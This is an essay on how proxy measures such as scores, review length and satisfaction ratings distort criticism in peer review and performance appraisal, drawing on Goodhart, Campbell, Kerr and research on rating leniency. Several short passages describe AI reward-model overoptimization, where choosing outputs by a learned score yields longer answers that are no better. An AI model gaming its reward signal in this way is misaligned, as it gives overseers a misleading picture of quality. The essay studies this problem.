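# Proxy measures of quality in feedback and review, and how they distort criticism

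## Quality, proxies and the three ways criticism is distorted

People use feedback and review to find out how good a piece of work is. Managers appraise employees, students rate teachers, customers rate sellers, and scientists referee one another's papers. Usually somebody then acts on the judgement by promoting, buying or publishing. Because quality is hard to observe, the people who run these systems rely on proxies such as star ratings, scores out of ten, the length of a written review, or the satisfaction of the person under review. Once a proxy brings rewards, critics have a reason to produce it whether or not their judgement is accurate.

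In an invented case, a researcher referees a conference paper reporting that a tutoring programme raised pupils' marks. The schools in the study had volunteered, and the paper compares them with schools that had not. Keen schools might well have improved anyway. The referee thinks this flaw is fatal and would privately give the paper 3 out of 10. But the referee will probably meet the authors one day, and the conference asks authors to rate the reviews they receive. So the referee gives the paper 5 and writes 1,100 courteous words, which summarise it, praise the writing, list some typing errors, suggest nine further references and remark near the end that the authors "might wish to say more about the choice of schools". The referee has also noticed that the pupil numbers in two tables disagree, but leaves this out because raising it would probably mean weeks of argument.

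The conference can record the score of 5, the report's 1,100 words and nine references, the date it arrived and the authors' rating of it. Software could score its politeness. But the conference can't tell from any of these measures whether the referee believes the 5, or whether the remark about the choice of schools is a quibble or a reason to reject. Suppose that two other referees missed the flaw and each gave a 6, and that the conference accepts papers averaging 5.5 or more. The paper gets in with an average of 5.67, whereas an honest 3 from the first referee would have lowered the average to 5.0 and kept it out.

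### Two levels of proxy

The *target quality* is what the people using a judgement want to know, here the soundness of the paper. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity they use in its place. The *critic* gives the judgement, the *recipient* is the person whose work is judged, and the *decision-maker* acts on the result. In the example these are the referee, the authors and the conference chairs. Any of them may be a person or an AI model, and one person may hold several roles. For example, authors who rate their reviews are also critics of the referee, and they have an obvious interest in the verdict.

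Discussions of review often conflate two kinds of proxy. Scores, star ratings and acceptance stand for the quality of the work, while a report's length, its tone and the authors' satisfaction with it stand for the quality of the criticism. A review that gives only a score of 3, with no reasons, may be accurate but is useless as criticism, and a review with the wrong score can still be useful.

An organiser who mixes them up may see authors grow happier with their reviews and conclude that reviewing has improved, when referees are only giving higher scores. Rewarding a proxy at one level can also distort a proxy at the other. The conference in the example rewarded the referee for pleasing authors, which is a proxy for good criticism, and this distorted the score, which is a proxy for good work, even though nobody rewarded the referee for overrating the paper. A chair who checked only the scores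 would not notice that the 5 was too high.

It also matters that someone has stated the goal. Braganza (2022) argues in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* that people in competitive systems can't notice a measure drifting away from its goal without some notion of that goal, however hard it is to define. Conference organizers who have never decided what reviews are for can't tell whether longer reviews are better.

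### Softening, padding and withholding

*Softening* means reporting a more favourable judgement than the critic holds, such as giving a 5 to work the critic thinks deserves a 3. Satisfaction ratings and tone scores both encourage it. The referee could have been courteous without softening, by giving a 3 and kindly explaining that the comparison between schools cannot support the conclusion. But a courteous evasion scores as well on tone as a courteous rejection, and it is easier to write and less likely to annoy anyone.

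The typing errors and the nine references are *padding*, material that makes criticism look more thorough without adding information. A conference encourages padding by counting words or comments. Again, length is not a problem in itself, since a review may be long because the paper has many faults. But padding wastes time and hides important criticism. The chairs have to find the one sentence that matters, about the choice of schools, among fifty others with nothing to mark it out.

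Leaving out the mismatch between the tables is an example of *withholding*, which means not reporting a criticism, or not submitting a review at all, because reporting would harm the critic. Critics who withhold do very well on proxies that count trouble, such as complaints, appeals and bad ratings in return. Withholding is probably the hardest of the three distortions to detect afterwards, because an unwritten remark leaves nothing to check. With the other two, someone can compare a softened score with other referees' scores, or read a padded report and find it thin.

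### Where the idea comes from

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure stops tracking its target once people are rewarded or selected on it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about money. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) recounts that Goodhart and a co-author, Crockett, had asked in 1970 whether the quantity of money predicted changes in output and prices, and at first the relationship looked quite stable. Central banks were then beginning to set monetary targets to help control inflation. Each country picked the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of adding up the money in an economy) with the steadiest record. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In a recollection reposted in *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart says the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates that countries had chosen as targets.

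That year Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that a regularity seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when people use it for control. He described this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He later remarked that authorities that have set a target like to show that they have met it, so they may tolerate manipulation they can see. A conference that has promised its authors friendlier reviews has the same reason not to examine too closely how the reviews became friendlier.

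Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, made a similar argument about social indicators such as crime figures and test scores. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), who separate several ways in which heavy optimisation on a metric fails in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, grant that Campbell arguably got there first. He argued that the more people use an indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors who were paid according to each disadvantaged pupil's gain in test scores taught the answers to specific items on the final test. This made the scores a worse measure and also made the teaching worse. Criticism can suffer in both ways: the referee's score of 5 misleads the chairs, and the authors get a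 worse review than the referee could have written.

The wording that most people quote came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), about the audit of British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her sentence condensed a formulation that Keith Hoskin had published the year before. It concerned examination performance, as FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in an open-scholarship glossary, notes. Strathern's example was the upper second, a good but common class of British degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another. A referee's score would similarly become less useful for distinguishing papers if authors came to regard 6 as the least a decent paper should get.

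Strathern also makes a stronger claim than Goodhart. She says that the measure stops being good, whereas he said only that regularities *tend* to collapse. *Goodhart as epistemologist* objects to the popular reading on these grounds. It argues that Goodhart was not against targets in general, and given his job could hardly have been, and that opposing all targets comes close to opposing any use of results to guide decisions. The objection seems right. A review score may lose only some of its information when rewards depend on it, and the loss will differ between systems, so one should ask how much is lost in each.

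Other fields have their own names for the problem. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) call it "proxy failure" and ask whether examples from economics, machine learning and ecology share a mechanism or only look alike.

The management paper *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, lists systems that reward the behaviour their designers want to discourage. In one example about criticism, organisations hope for candour and early warning of bad news but often reward people for reporting good news, true or not, and for agreeing with the boss.

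Kerr's most detailed example is an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. It measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders complained loudly when the company paid them too little, but they usually accepted an overpayment "in courteous silence". New staff soon learned the informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" The policyholders were in effect critics of the company's accuracy, but reporting an overpayment would have cost them money, so the company's proxy missed most overpayments.

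Another case concerns critics whose pay depended on their verdict. In Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists who examined elderly or disabled people for a competency hearing earned $325 if they judged the person incapacitated and $125 if they judged the person competent. Of 598 proceedings that began and finished in 1993, 570 (about 95%) ended in a finding of incapacity. Kerr plainly attributes this to the fees, but the figures alone can't establish that. Perhaps families seldom start such proceedings unless the case is clear, and Kerr gives no comparison with a county that paid a flat fee. Most of the article's evidence has the same limitation, because the size of the incentive's effect is a guess even where the incentive is easy to see.

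### Taking the measure for the thing

Kerr's insurance clerks knew that a policyholder who didn't complain had not necessarily been paid the correct amount. People can also lose sight of the difference between a measure and what it stands for. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) calls this *surrogation*, in which managers act as though a performance measure were the strategic aim it represents. For example, a manager whose job is to make customers happier comes to think that the customer survey score *is* customer happiness.

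Their explanation draws on attribute substitution, the tendency to answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing the swap. Choi and colleagues predicted that managers would substitute a measure for the aim most when their pay depended on that measure alone, and less when it depended on several. Two experiments supported the prediction. A plausible reason is that several measures sometimes conflict, and people then remember that none of them is the aim itself. A rational pursuit of money doesn't fully explain the habit, since it persisted after the experimenters removed the incentive, and even when maximising the measure cost the participants something. Later experiments by Paul Black and colleagues found that managers may surrogate on a measure merely because someone has shown it to them, even if their pay doesn't depend on it.

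The participants in these studies were making business decisions, so applying the result to referees is an inference. The inference is worrying because a referee who pads only to meet a word count knows the review is thin and could do better if the rule changed, whereas one who has come to believe that long reviews are thorough would keep padding. Decision-makers can surrogate too. A chair who sorts submissions by average score every year may stop thinking of the average as a summary of referees' opinions.

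### Why anyone uses proxies

Decision-makers should sometimes ignore the numbers and read the work, but they can't always do without proxies. A conference with limited places has to rank its papers, and Braganza points out that ranking requires a single scale, which means reducing a complicated judgement to a number. A journal has to decide whether to accept a study before anyone knows whether it will replicate, and it can't send each paper to fifty reviewers.

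Medicine faces the same constraint. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) describes how AIDS trials have used viral load and counts of CD4 immune cells in place of deaths, because waiting for deaths often takes years. Statisticians have long known that a treatment can improve the proxy and worsen the outcome that matters, even when the two are strongly associated. This can happen without any cheating, so a proxy with an excellent record may still mislead.

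Direct assessment has problems too, one of which is that assessors disagree. Kerr's article almost went unpublished in 1975 because its two reviewers split, and the editor had to break the tie. The reviewers disliked the tone, though nobody denied that the content was relevant. To get the article published, Kerr added some data, which he calls "the great academic cure-all", and let a copy editor subdue the prose. Surface features weighed heavily even though the reviewers had the whole manuscript. The American Interest's *The Costs of Accountability* (2015), an essay hostile to the fashion for metrics, concedes that standardised measurement often beats judgement from personal experience, particularly where one practitioner sees too few cases to develop a feel for them.

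A proxy can also be accurate, at least while nobody gains from scoring well on it. If conference organizers ignore word counts, the length of a review may be a fair sign of care, since referees who read closely tend to have more to say. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators under ordinary teaching but lost this value when the scores became the goal of teaching.

Campbell's best illustration compared vote totals and census figures from Chicago. Officials took elaborate precautions against fraud in the voting and very few in the census, yet people distrusted the vote totals and trusted the census, and Campbell thought they were right to. Votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions for decades, so there was little reason to corrupt it. Even without that pressure, the census missed many young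 Black men. A conference can't easily protect its review scores in the same way, because it collects them to make decisions. Braganza argues that any proxy in a competitive system becomes a target for the people competing. If so, a conference that finds review length informative and starts to pick its best referees by it gives referees a reason to write more.

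## How a score separates from the quality it tracks

Scores can mislead when referees write more because the conference rewards length, but a score can also stop tracking quality even when everyone is honest. Manheim and Garrabrant start from an organiser who accepts everything above some cut-off on a metric, and describe four ways this goes wrong. The four often occur together but need different remedies.

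### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The *regressional* variant occurs whenever the metric contains noise. A conference that accepts its highest-scoring papers gets good ones, along with some that happened to draw generous referees. Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant the simplest, and also the most fundamental because it affects every inexact metric.

In the *extremal* variant, selection reaches cases unlike those in which people first observed the relationship. Suppose a conference studies its past reviews, nearly all of them between 200 and 1,000 words, and finds that the longer ones were more useful. It then gives a surprise prize to the longest review of the year, which is 6,000 words long because the referee copied out half the paper. Nobody knew about the prize, so nobody was gaming it. Perhaps the benefit of length had always levelled off at around 1,000 words, and the organisers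 wrongly assumed that it kept growing. Or perhaps very long reviews come about differently from ordinary ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the problem to extrapolating beyond one's data, and warns that it is harder to anticipate than the regressional variant because behaviour changes sharply.

The *causal* variant arises when organisers act on the metric without acting on what made it informative. A conference that demands at least 800 words will get longer reviews, but its referees won't necessarily read more carefully. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a version for AI. If informative answers tend to be long, a model trained to score answers may give longer ones higher scores, and choosing answers by score then produces longer answers that are no better. Even a helpful intervention can weaken a metric. A template with headings may improve everybody's reviews,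 but a well-organised review then no longer indicates a careful referee.

The *adversarial* variant requires other people with their own goals. Authors who want their papers accepted may suggest referees they know to be lenient, so a conference that selects on score is partly selecting authors who know lenient referees. Sometimes the organiser's own reward creates the behaviour. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The referee who raised a 3 to a 5 because authors would be rating the reviews is an example of this effect.

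### How much of a high score is luck

The regressional case is simple enough to work out exactly. Let Q be a paper's quality, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and assume it follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). The score is P = Q + e, where e is a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance s², independent of quality. Scores are now in units of the standard deviation of quality, with 0 as the average, so a 3 is outstanding.

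Suppose a paper scores p. If its quality is q, its error must have been p − q. The probability of quality q is proportional to exp(−q²/2), and the probability of the error is proportional to exp(−(p − q)²/2s²). Multiplying the two shows that the likeliest quality is the one that minimises

q² + (p − q)²/s².

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives 2q − 2(p − q)/s² = 0, and so q = p/(1 + s²). The product of two bell curves is another bell curve, which is symmetric about its peak, so the likeliest quality is also the expected quality:

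E[Q | P = p] = p/(1 + s²).

If the noise varies as much as quality does, then s² = 1 and a paper scoring 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. Only about one such paper in sixty is at least as good as its score. By the same formula, a paper scoring −3 has an expected quality of −1.5, but a conference that rejects it won't learn that the score was too low.

*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to beat, because an organiser who knows how noisy the scores are can apply the formula. When every paper's score is equally noisy, the correction lowers expectations but leaves the ranking alone, so the conference accepts the same papers. The correction matters more when some scores are noisier than others. Averaging four independent referees cuts the variance of the error from 1 to 1/4. A paper that averages 1.5 from four referees then has an expected quality of 1.2, which is higher than the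 1.0 expected of a paper with a 2 from one referee. But this relies on the referees making independent mistakes. If all four overlook the same problem, such as how schools came to be in a study, averaging their scores won't remove the error.

### Errors with heavy tails

When the error in a score is normally distributed, raising the cut-off always raises expected quality. If s² = 1, expected quality rises by half a point for every extra point of score, without limit. Other error distributions can give a different result.

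Suppose instead that referees score every paper perfectly, except that one paper in a thousand, good or bad, gains 6 points through a data-entry error. If the conference accepts papers scoring 2 or more, about 96% of them are good and their average quality is about 2.3. With a cut-off of 3, almost half of the accepted papers are there by mistake and average quality falls to 1.9. With a cut-off of 4, about 97% are there by mistake, because papers of quality 4 are much rarer than data-entry errors. Average quality is then 0.2, barely better than accepting papers at random.

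In this example the errors are never larger than 6, so quality would recover at very high cut-offs. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what happens when there is no largest error. Their theorem needs three conditions:

- Quality and error are independent.
- The error is *subexponential*, which means roughly that when two such errors add up to something huge, one of them is almost certainly responsible for nearly all of it. Lognormal and power-law distributions have this property.
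- Quality has a finite mean and a sufficiently thinner upper tail than the error. Formally, tᵏ · Pr(Q > t)/Pr(e > t) goes to zero as t grows, for some k greater than 1.

Then E[Q | P ≥ t] approaches E[Q] as the cut-off t rises, so extremely harsh selection on the score yields works of only average quality. They also prove that expected quality grows without limit as t rises if quality has no upper bound and the error's tail is so thin that Pr(e > t + 1)/Pr(e > t) goes to zero, as it does for normal noise.

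An earlier forum post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, explains the intuition. Under a normal distribution, a value at least 4 standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least 5 above it. Extreme values are so improbable that a very high score most likely combines some quality with some luck. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, the higher a value already is, the more likely it is to be at least one unit higher. A very high score then most likely comes almost entirely from one component, whichever has the heavier tail. If that component is quality, this works in the conference's favour.

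Scores out of ten have a maximum, so they can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The theorem is more worrying for open-ended proxies such as word counts, downloads or "helpful" votes. An organiser could cap these, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a cap loses information when the true values are heavy-tailed.

Several readers of the forum post objected to the assumption of independence. One pointed out that a proposal might contain very clever manipulation of its judge, in which case the judge's error would be nothing like random noise. Kwa and colleagues agree that independence is a strong assumption, and they give an example of how their favorable result can fail without it. Suppose referees score excellent and terrible papers perfectly, but their errors on middling papers, those with quality between −1 and 1, are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation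 of 2. Almost all of the very highest scores then go to middling papers with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of expected quality in this example as 0. On the conditions they state, it should be 1, the top of the middling band, because the better middling papers need smaller errors to reach a given score. With either limit, selecting for higher scores eventually stops improving expected quality.

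They also tested two reward models, which are AI models trained to score other models' outputs, and found mostly thin tails. Training against such scores can still make outputs worse, so they suspect that the errors in these scores depend on the quality of the output.

In the example above, a conference with a cut-off of 4 does far worse than one with a cut-off of 2, and it has still had to review the papers. This counts against another reader's objection to the word "catastrophic", which was that ending up with average quality is no worse than not selecting at all. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the metric too far is useless, from a strong law, under which it harms the goal. They also find that which law holds depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal.

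### Rewarding one task out of two

So far, nobody has changed their behavior in response to the metric. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who does. The worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Their leading example is teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Supporters of such pay expect teachers to work harder, and opponents expect them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

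In the model the worker chooses how much effort to give each task, at a personal cost C that depends on all of them. The efforts produce a benefit B for the employer and a noisy measurement x. The employer pays a fixed amount plus α for each unit of x. Suppose that task 1 is measurable and task 2 isn't. If the worker does some of both, the best rate of reward for task 1 is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

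Here B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task, and C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how fast the cost of further effort on each task rises as the worker does more of it. As in older theories of pay, the denominator lowers the reward when the measurement is noisy (large σ²) or the worker dislikes risk (large r). The numerator is new. When the tasks compete for the worker's time, C₁₂ is positive, and the employer should reward task 1 less the more valuable task 2 is, so the best reward can even be negative. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should reward task 1 more.

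Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a flat wage is sometimes best even for a worker who doesn't mind risk, when the work is worthless without the unmeasured task. They assume that people will do some work without extra pay and don't much care how they divide it. On a flat wage, such workers will split their time as the employer asks, but if the measured task earns even slightly more, they move all their time to it.

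Reviewing fits this model quite well. Suppose an hour of checking a paper's analysis adds 3 to the value of a review and 1 to its score, while an hour of padding adds nothing to the value and 2 to the score. A reviewer with six hours, whose pay depends on score alone, will spend all six padding. The review will score 12 and have no value, whereas six hours of checking would have given it a score of 6 and a value of 18.

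Most reviewers care somewhat about doing the job properly. Suppose a reviewer cares as much about adding one point to the review's value as about earning one unit of money. Each hour of work is more tiresome than the last, so the first is as bad as losing 0.5 units of money, the second 1.5, the third 2.5 and so on. The reviewer picks the more rewarding activity and stops when another hour isn't worth the effort.

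| Pay per point of score | Gain from an hour of checking | Gain from an hour of padding | What the reviewer does | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | checks for 3 hours | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | checks for 5 hours | 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | pads for 8 hours | 16 | 0 |

The reviewer switches to padding when pay exceeds 3 per point. An organiser who sees only the scores will think the highest rate of pay is a great success, since it more than triples the score. Cutting pay from 4 to 2 restores the checking, but cutting it to 0 loses two hours of useful work, because the reward also encouraged the reviewer to keep going. Weak incentives lose more useful work when reviewers care less. A reviewer who doesn't care at all will do nothing for flat pay and will only pad if paid by score, so no rate gets useful work from that person.

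Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that an employer can encourage a task by making the alternatives less attractive. Organisers could discourage padding in this way by setting a word limit on reviews. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. A conference could pay an assistant for each faulty reference found, and pay referees a flat fee to judge only whether a paper's conclusions follow.

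The supporting evidence comes from business. Electronics firms, for example, were more likely to employ their own salespeople where it was hard to measure what each one sold. This fits the theory, but it is only a correlation, and selling components is very different from refereeing papers.

### The critic's trade-off

The reviewer in that example had to choose how to spend time. A critic who has already read the work and formed an opinion must still decide what to report. Let q be the critic's true opinion, r the reported score and m the top mark. Suppose the critic chooses r, no higher than m, to minimise

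(r − q)² + c(m − r).

The first term is the discomfort of being inaccurate, which grows quickly as the report moves away from the truth. The second is the cost of giving bad news, where each point below the top mark costs the critic c. The derivative with respect to r is 2(r − q) − c, and setting it to zero gives

r = q + c/2.

The critic softens whenever c is above zero, however much they value accuracy, because a very small exaggeration adds almost nothing to the squared term but reduces the bad news in proportion to its size.

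The referee who thought a paper deserved 3 and gave it 5 had a c of 4. With the same c, the referee would give a 7 to a paper worth 5 and a 10, the highest mark, to papers worth 8 or 9. Kartik finds the same pattern in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, using a fuller model where the reader of the report also reasons about the writer's motives. In this model, reports are almost always inflated, and the best cases share the highest messages however strong the deterrent to lying is. For scores below the top mark, a chair who knew every referee's c could subtract c/2 and recover the true opinions. In practice, c varies among referees and nobody records it, so inflation deprives chairs of information as well as raising the average.

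Kusterer and Sliwka (2022), in *Social Preferences and Rating Biases in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, show what c consists of, using a more general version of the model. The upward shift, written c/2 here, equals the critic's concern for the recipient times what the recipient gains from a higher rating, divided by the weight the critic puts on accuracy. That weight may come from conscience or from pay. A real referee's c would also include any personal downside of giving a low mark, such as an awkward meeting with the authors.

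An online experiment tested the model with 780 workers, who typed out text from hard-to-read images. A stranger acting as supervisor saw each worker's results from one page out of ten, or four in some groups, and estimated the worker's overall percentage of correct entries. The true average was about 42.5%. When nothing depended on the rating, supervisors who saw one page gave an average of 43.2%. When a higher rating earned the worker more money, the average rose to 51.5%. When supervisors also earned more for accuracy, it fell to 46.7%. The supervisors were anonymous, would never deal with the workers again and didn't pay the bonus themselves, so goodwill towards a stranger was apparently enough to raise ratings by about 8 points.

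The bonus also seemed to raise ratings by about the same amount for strong and weak workers, as the formula r = q + c/2 implies, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference. Contrary to another prediction, supervisors who were more generous in a separate task of dividing money were not consistently more lenient. Those the task classed as prosocial took 28% longer over their ratings than the more self-interested ones and tended to be more accurate. A kind critic may care more about both the recipient and getting the answer right, and these motives move c in opposite directions.

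Golman and Bhatia (2012), in *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression*, offer a rival explanation, in which the critic wants only to be accurate but minds underrating someone more than overrating them. In their example, a manager knows that employees' competence averages 50 with a standard deviation of 8, and sees a performance signal whose error has a standard deviation of 6. The manager considers underrating six times worse than overrating. One employee appears to be a 60 and another a 40. The manager allows for luck, as the formula for noisy scores does, and arrives at best estimates of 56.4 and 43.6. The manager then adds 5.1 to each to reduce the risk of underrating, giving ratings of 61.5 and 48.7.

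Giving critics better information can help distinguish between the two explanations. Critics who inflate ratings for fear of underrating someone should inflate them less when they know more, while critics who want to help the recipient should give the same average rating. When Kusterer and Sliwka showed supervisors four pages instead of one, the average rating with a bonus at stake fell only from 51.5 to 50.4. This favours the wish to help, at least among strangers online. It also suggests that giving a referee more time with a paper would make the score more accurate but not much less inflated.

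### When a measure survives pressure

Rewarding a score does no harm if the fastest way to raise it is to improve the work. In the reviewing example, the reviewer padded because padding earned 2 points an hour and checking earned 1. If editors struck out most of the padding, so that an hour of it earned only half a point, even a reviewer who cared only about the score would check the analysis. But checking has to keep earning more than padding after the first hour. Once a reviewer has checked everything that is easy to check, padding may become the faster way to gain another point.

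A measure can also stay informative when scoring well on it improves nothing. The textbook chapter *Signalling* sets out the standard economic model of education as a signal. In this model, employers can see workers' education but not their ability, and education is easier for abler workers to get. Abler workers therefore get more of it, so employers can use it to judge ability even if nobody learned anything useful at school.

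Publishing data and code might work as a signal of this kind for papers. Suppose it takes 1 unit of effort for researchers with a sound paper and 3 for researchers with a faulty one, who must first hide the fault. If a badge for open data is worth 2 units of effort to researchers, only those with sound papers will seek it, and the badge will identify sound papers perfectly. If its value rises to 4, perhaps because universities start to count badges when hiring, everyone will seek it and it will no longer distinguish sound papers from faulty ones. The signal works only while the badge's value is between the amounts of effort the two groups need.

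*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives a more pessimistic signalling argument. In its model, people differ both in what they would do if nobody were watching and in how easily they can game the measure. An observer who sees a high score can't tell which of the two produced it. As the stakes rise, the score becomes more informative about people's ability to game the measure and less informative about what they would do unobserved. Adding observers can also make the score less informative for the existing ones. For example, a conference's scores might become less informative to its chairs once employers read them too.

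Raising the stakes of a test can make its scores more informative. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) compared similar students in Brazil who took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes check on schools or as an admission exam for the country's top universities. The high-stakes scores better predicted how students later did at college. But raising the stakes also made the test less fair by widening the gap between richer and poorer students. This is consistent with richer families paying for test preparation, which is gaming or something like it.

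One possible reason is that some students don't try on a test that doesn't matter to them. Another is that whatever helps a student prepare for an exam, such as money or persistence, also helps at college. The first reason may well apply to referees, since a referee who expects nobody to read the report has little incentive to look at the tables. The second is harder to apply to them, because skill at adding references to a review has no obvious connection with noticing that the schools in a study had volunteered.

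## Softened judgements in performance appraisal

Many companies ask managers to rate each employee once a year and use the ratings to decide pay and promotion. A manager works with the employee before the rating and usually afterwards too, whereas a referee may never meet a paper's authors.

Two distortions are common in these ratings. *Leniency* is a rater's tendency to score work higher than it deserves. *Compression* is the clustering of ratings in a narrow range, so that good and poor work get similar scores. They often occur together but cause different problems.

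### From opinion to rating

Suppose a manager supervises six repair technicians, one of whom often leaves jobs half finished for colleagues to complete. The company rates performance from 1 to 5, where 3 means "meets expectations". The manager privately thinks this technician deserves a 2.

A manager considers rating a repair technician 2 but records a 3, for several reasons. The manager has seen only a few of the technician's jobs. Without spending a day on the year's repair records, the manager can't easily be sure that this technician is worse than the others, so a 3 feels safer. A 2 would also deny the technician the bonus that comes with a 3, and the technician might then resign just before winter, the busiest season. The manager's own bonus depends on how many repairs the team completes, so even a mediocre technician is worth keeping. The company also requires two pages of evidence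 for any rating below 3 but none for a 3, and the manager will have to explain the rating to the technician in person.

At the meeting, the manager says that it has been a solid year and that the technician could perhaps follow through more on some jobs. The technician leaves believing the rating was nearly a 4. The manager has now softened the judgement twice, first in reporting it to the company and then in telling the employee. In the model of the critic's trade-off, the bonus, the paperwork and the meeting all add to c, the penalty to the critic for each point below the top mark.

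*The Determinants and Performance Effects of Managers' Performance Evaluation Biases* (Bol, 2011) found that ratings in real appraisals were more lenient and more compressed where information about performance was harder to gather, and also where managers had strong relationships with their employees. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) cites earlier research in which managers inflated ratings to reward people they liked or to encourage loyalty, and sometimes marked down rebellious employees who were doing good work.

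### Reluctance to pass on bad news

People hesitate to deliver bad news even when they had no part in causing it. Psychologists call this the MUM effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes the experiment by Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser that established it in 1970. Participants who thought they were there to compare deodorants overheard that a man called Glenn Lester should phone home at once for either very good or very bad news. When Lester walked in, nine participants in the good-news group immediately gave him the whole message, but only two in the bad-news group did. The bad-news group was more likely to tell him to phone home without saying what kind of news to expect. Both groups said they felt equally responsible for passing the message on.

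Psychologists disagree about whether people who hesitate to give bad news are protecting themselves or the recipient. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson asked participants to give test results to someone secretly working with the experimenters. Participants who believed this person could see them were much slower to report a bad result than a good one, while those who believed they were out of sight reported both equally fast. This suggests that people hesitate partly to avoid looking callous.

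In *It's More Than Self-Presentation* (Dibble, 2017), students at an American college imagined that they had glimpsed a close friend's score on an exam the friend needed to pass to graduate on time, and that the friend then asked whether they knew the result. Some imagined the friend asking in person and others by text message or email. In the 309 responses analysed, reluctance to share the score averaged 5.44 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. How the friend asked made no difference. Fear of upsetting the friend predicted reluctance much better than fear of blame did, and fear of making a bad impression didn't significantly predict it.

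Both results may be right, since Bond and Anderson timed what people did and Dibble asked people how they would feel. A close friend also already knows you, so you have less need to manage their impression of you. Managers probably have more reason than either group to fear blame, because a manager who gives someone a 2 chose that rating, whereas the students were passing on a professor's mark for the friend's exam.

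Expecting to deliver feedback face to face seems to affect agreeable managers most. Yun and colleagues reported in 2005 that agreeable raters gave higher ratings than less agreeable ones when they expected such a meeting. Agreeable raters inflated their ratings less when they used a checklist of specific behaviours instead of an ordinary rating scale. A checklist may help because ticking "left jobs unfinished" feels more like reporting a fact than condemning a person.

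### Ratings that decide pay

If managers soften ratings because of their consequences, they should soften them less when there are no consequences. Taylor and Wherry predicted in 1951 that ratings for pay or promotion would be more lenient than ratings for research or employee development. Later studies were split about evenly on whether this was true. Jawahar and Williams combined 22 studies, covering 57,775 people, in which experimenters had varied the purpose of the rating.

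Ratings for pay or promotion were higher by 0.25 of a standard deviation on average (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.38). Random error spreads ratings out, which makes differences measured in standard deviations look smaller. Correcting for this gives the headline figure of 0.32. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the uncorrected difference is 0.2 points, the same average increase as if managers raised one employee in five by a full point and left the other ratings unchanged.

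Three of the studies had 92% of the participants, so Jawahar and Williams weighted every study equally. Weighting by size would have given an uncorrected average of 0.40, or 0.31 without the largest study. With equal weights, removing that study only lowers the average from 0.25 to 0.24.

The average hides some large differences:

| Comparison | Corrected effect of purpose, in standard deviations |
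|---|---|
| Real workplaces / laboratories | 0.41 / 0.09 |
| Managers and other workplace raters / students | 0.50 / 0.22 |
| Superiors rating subordinates / subordinates rating superiors | 0.40 / 0.09 |

Laboratory experiments with students therefore probably understate how much managers soften their ratings, though the laboratory figure comes from only six studies. The effect also varied widely between studies. Jawahar and Williams estimate that the true effect in a given setting could lie anywhere from −0.46 to 1.11, so ratings for pay may be harsher in some workplaces.

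The type of scale might also matter. The effect was 0.34 for ordinary rating scales. It was 0.18 for forced-choice scales, which psychologists introduced to prevent deliberate inflation, and 0.03 for scales that describe the behaviour each point represents. This pattern fits Yun's result with checklists, but the differences were not statistically significant, and there were only three studies of forced-choice scales and two of scales that describe behaviour.

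All these figures compare one set of ratings with another. If managers also soften ratings they make only for development, because they still have to sit through the meeting, the comparison will miss that part of the inflation.

### Answering for a rating

One proposed remedy is to make managers justify their ratings. *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability* (Mero and Motowidlo, 1995) tested accountability on 247 undergraduates, who worked through a simulated in-tray and watched a videotaped simulation in two sessions over two weeks. Jawahar and Williams take this experiment and one by Klimoski and Inks to suggest that accountability may reduce leniency, but add that there was little research on how to achieve this with real managers and subordinates.

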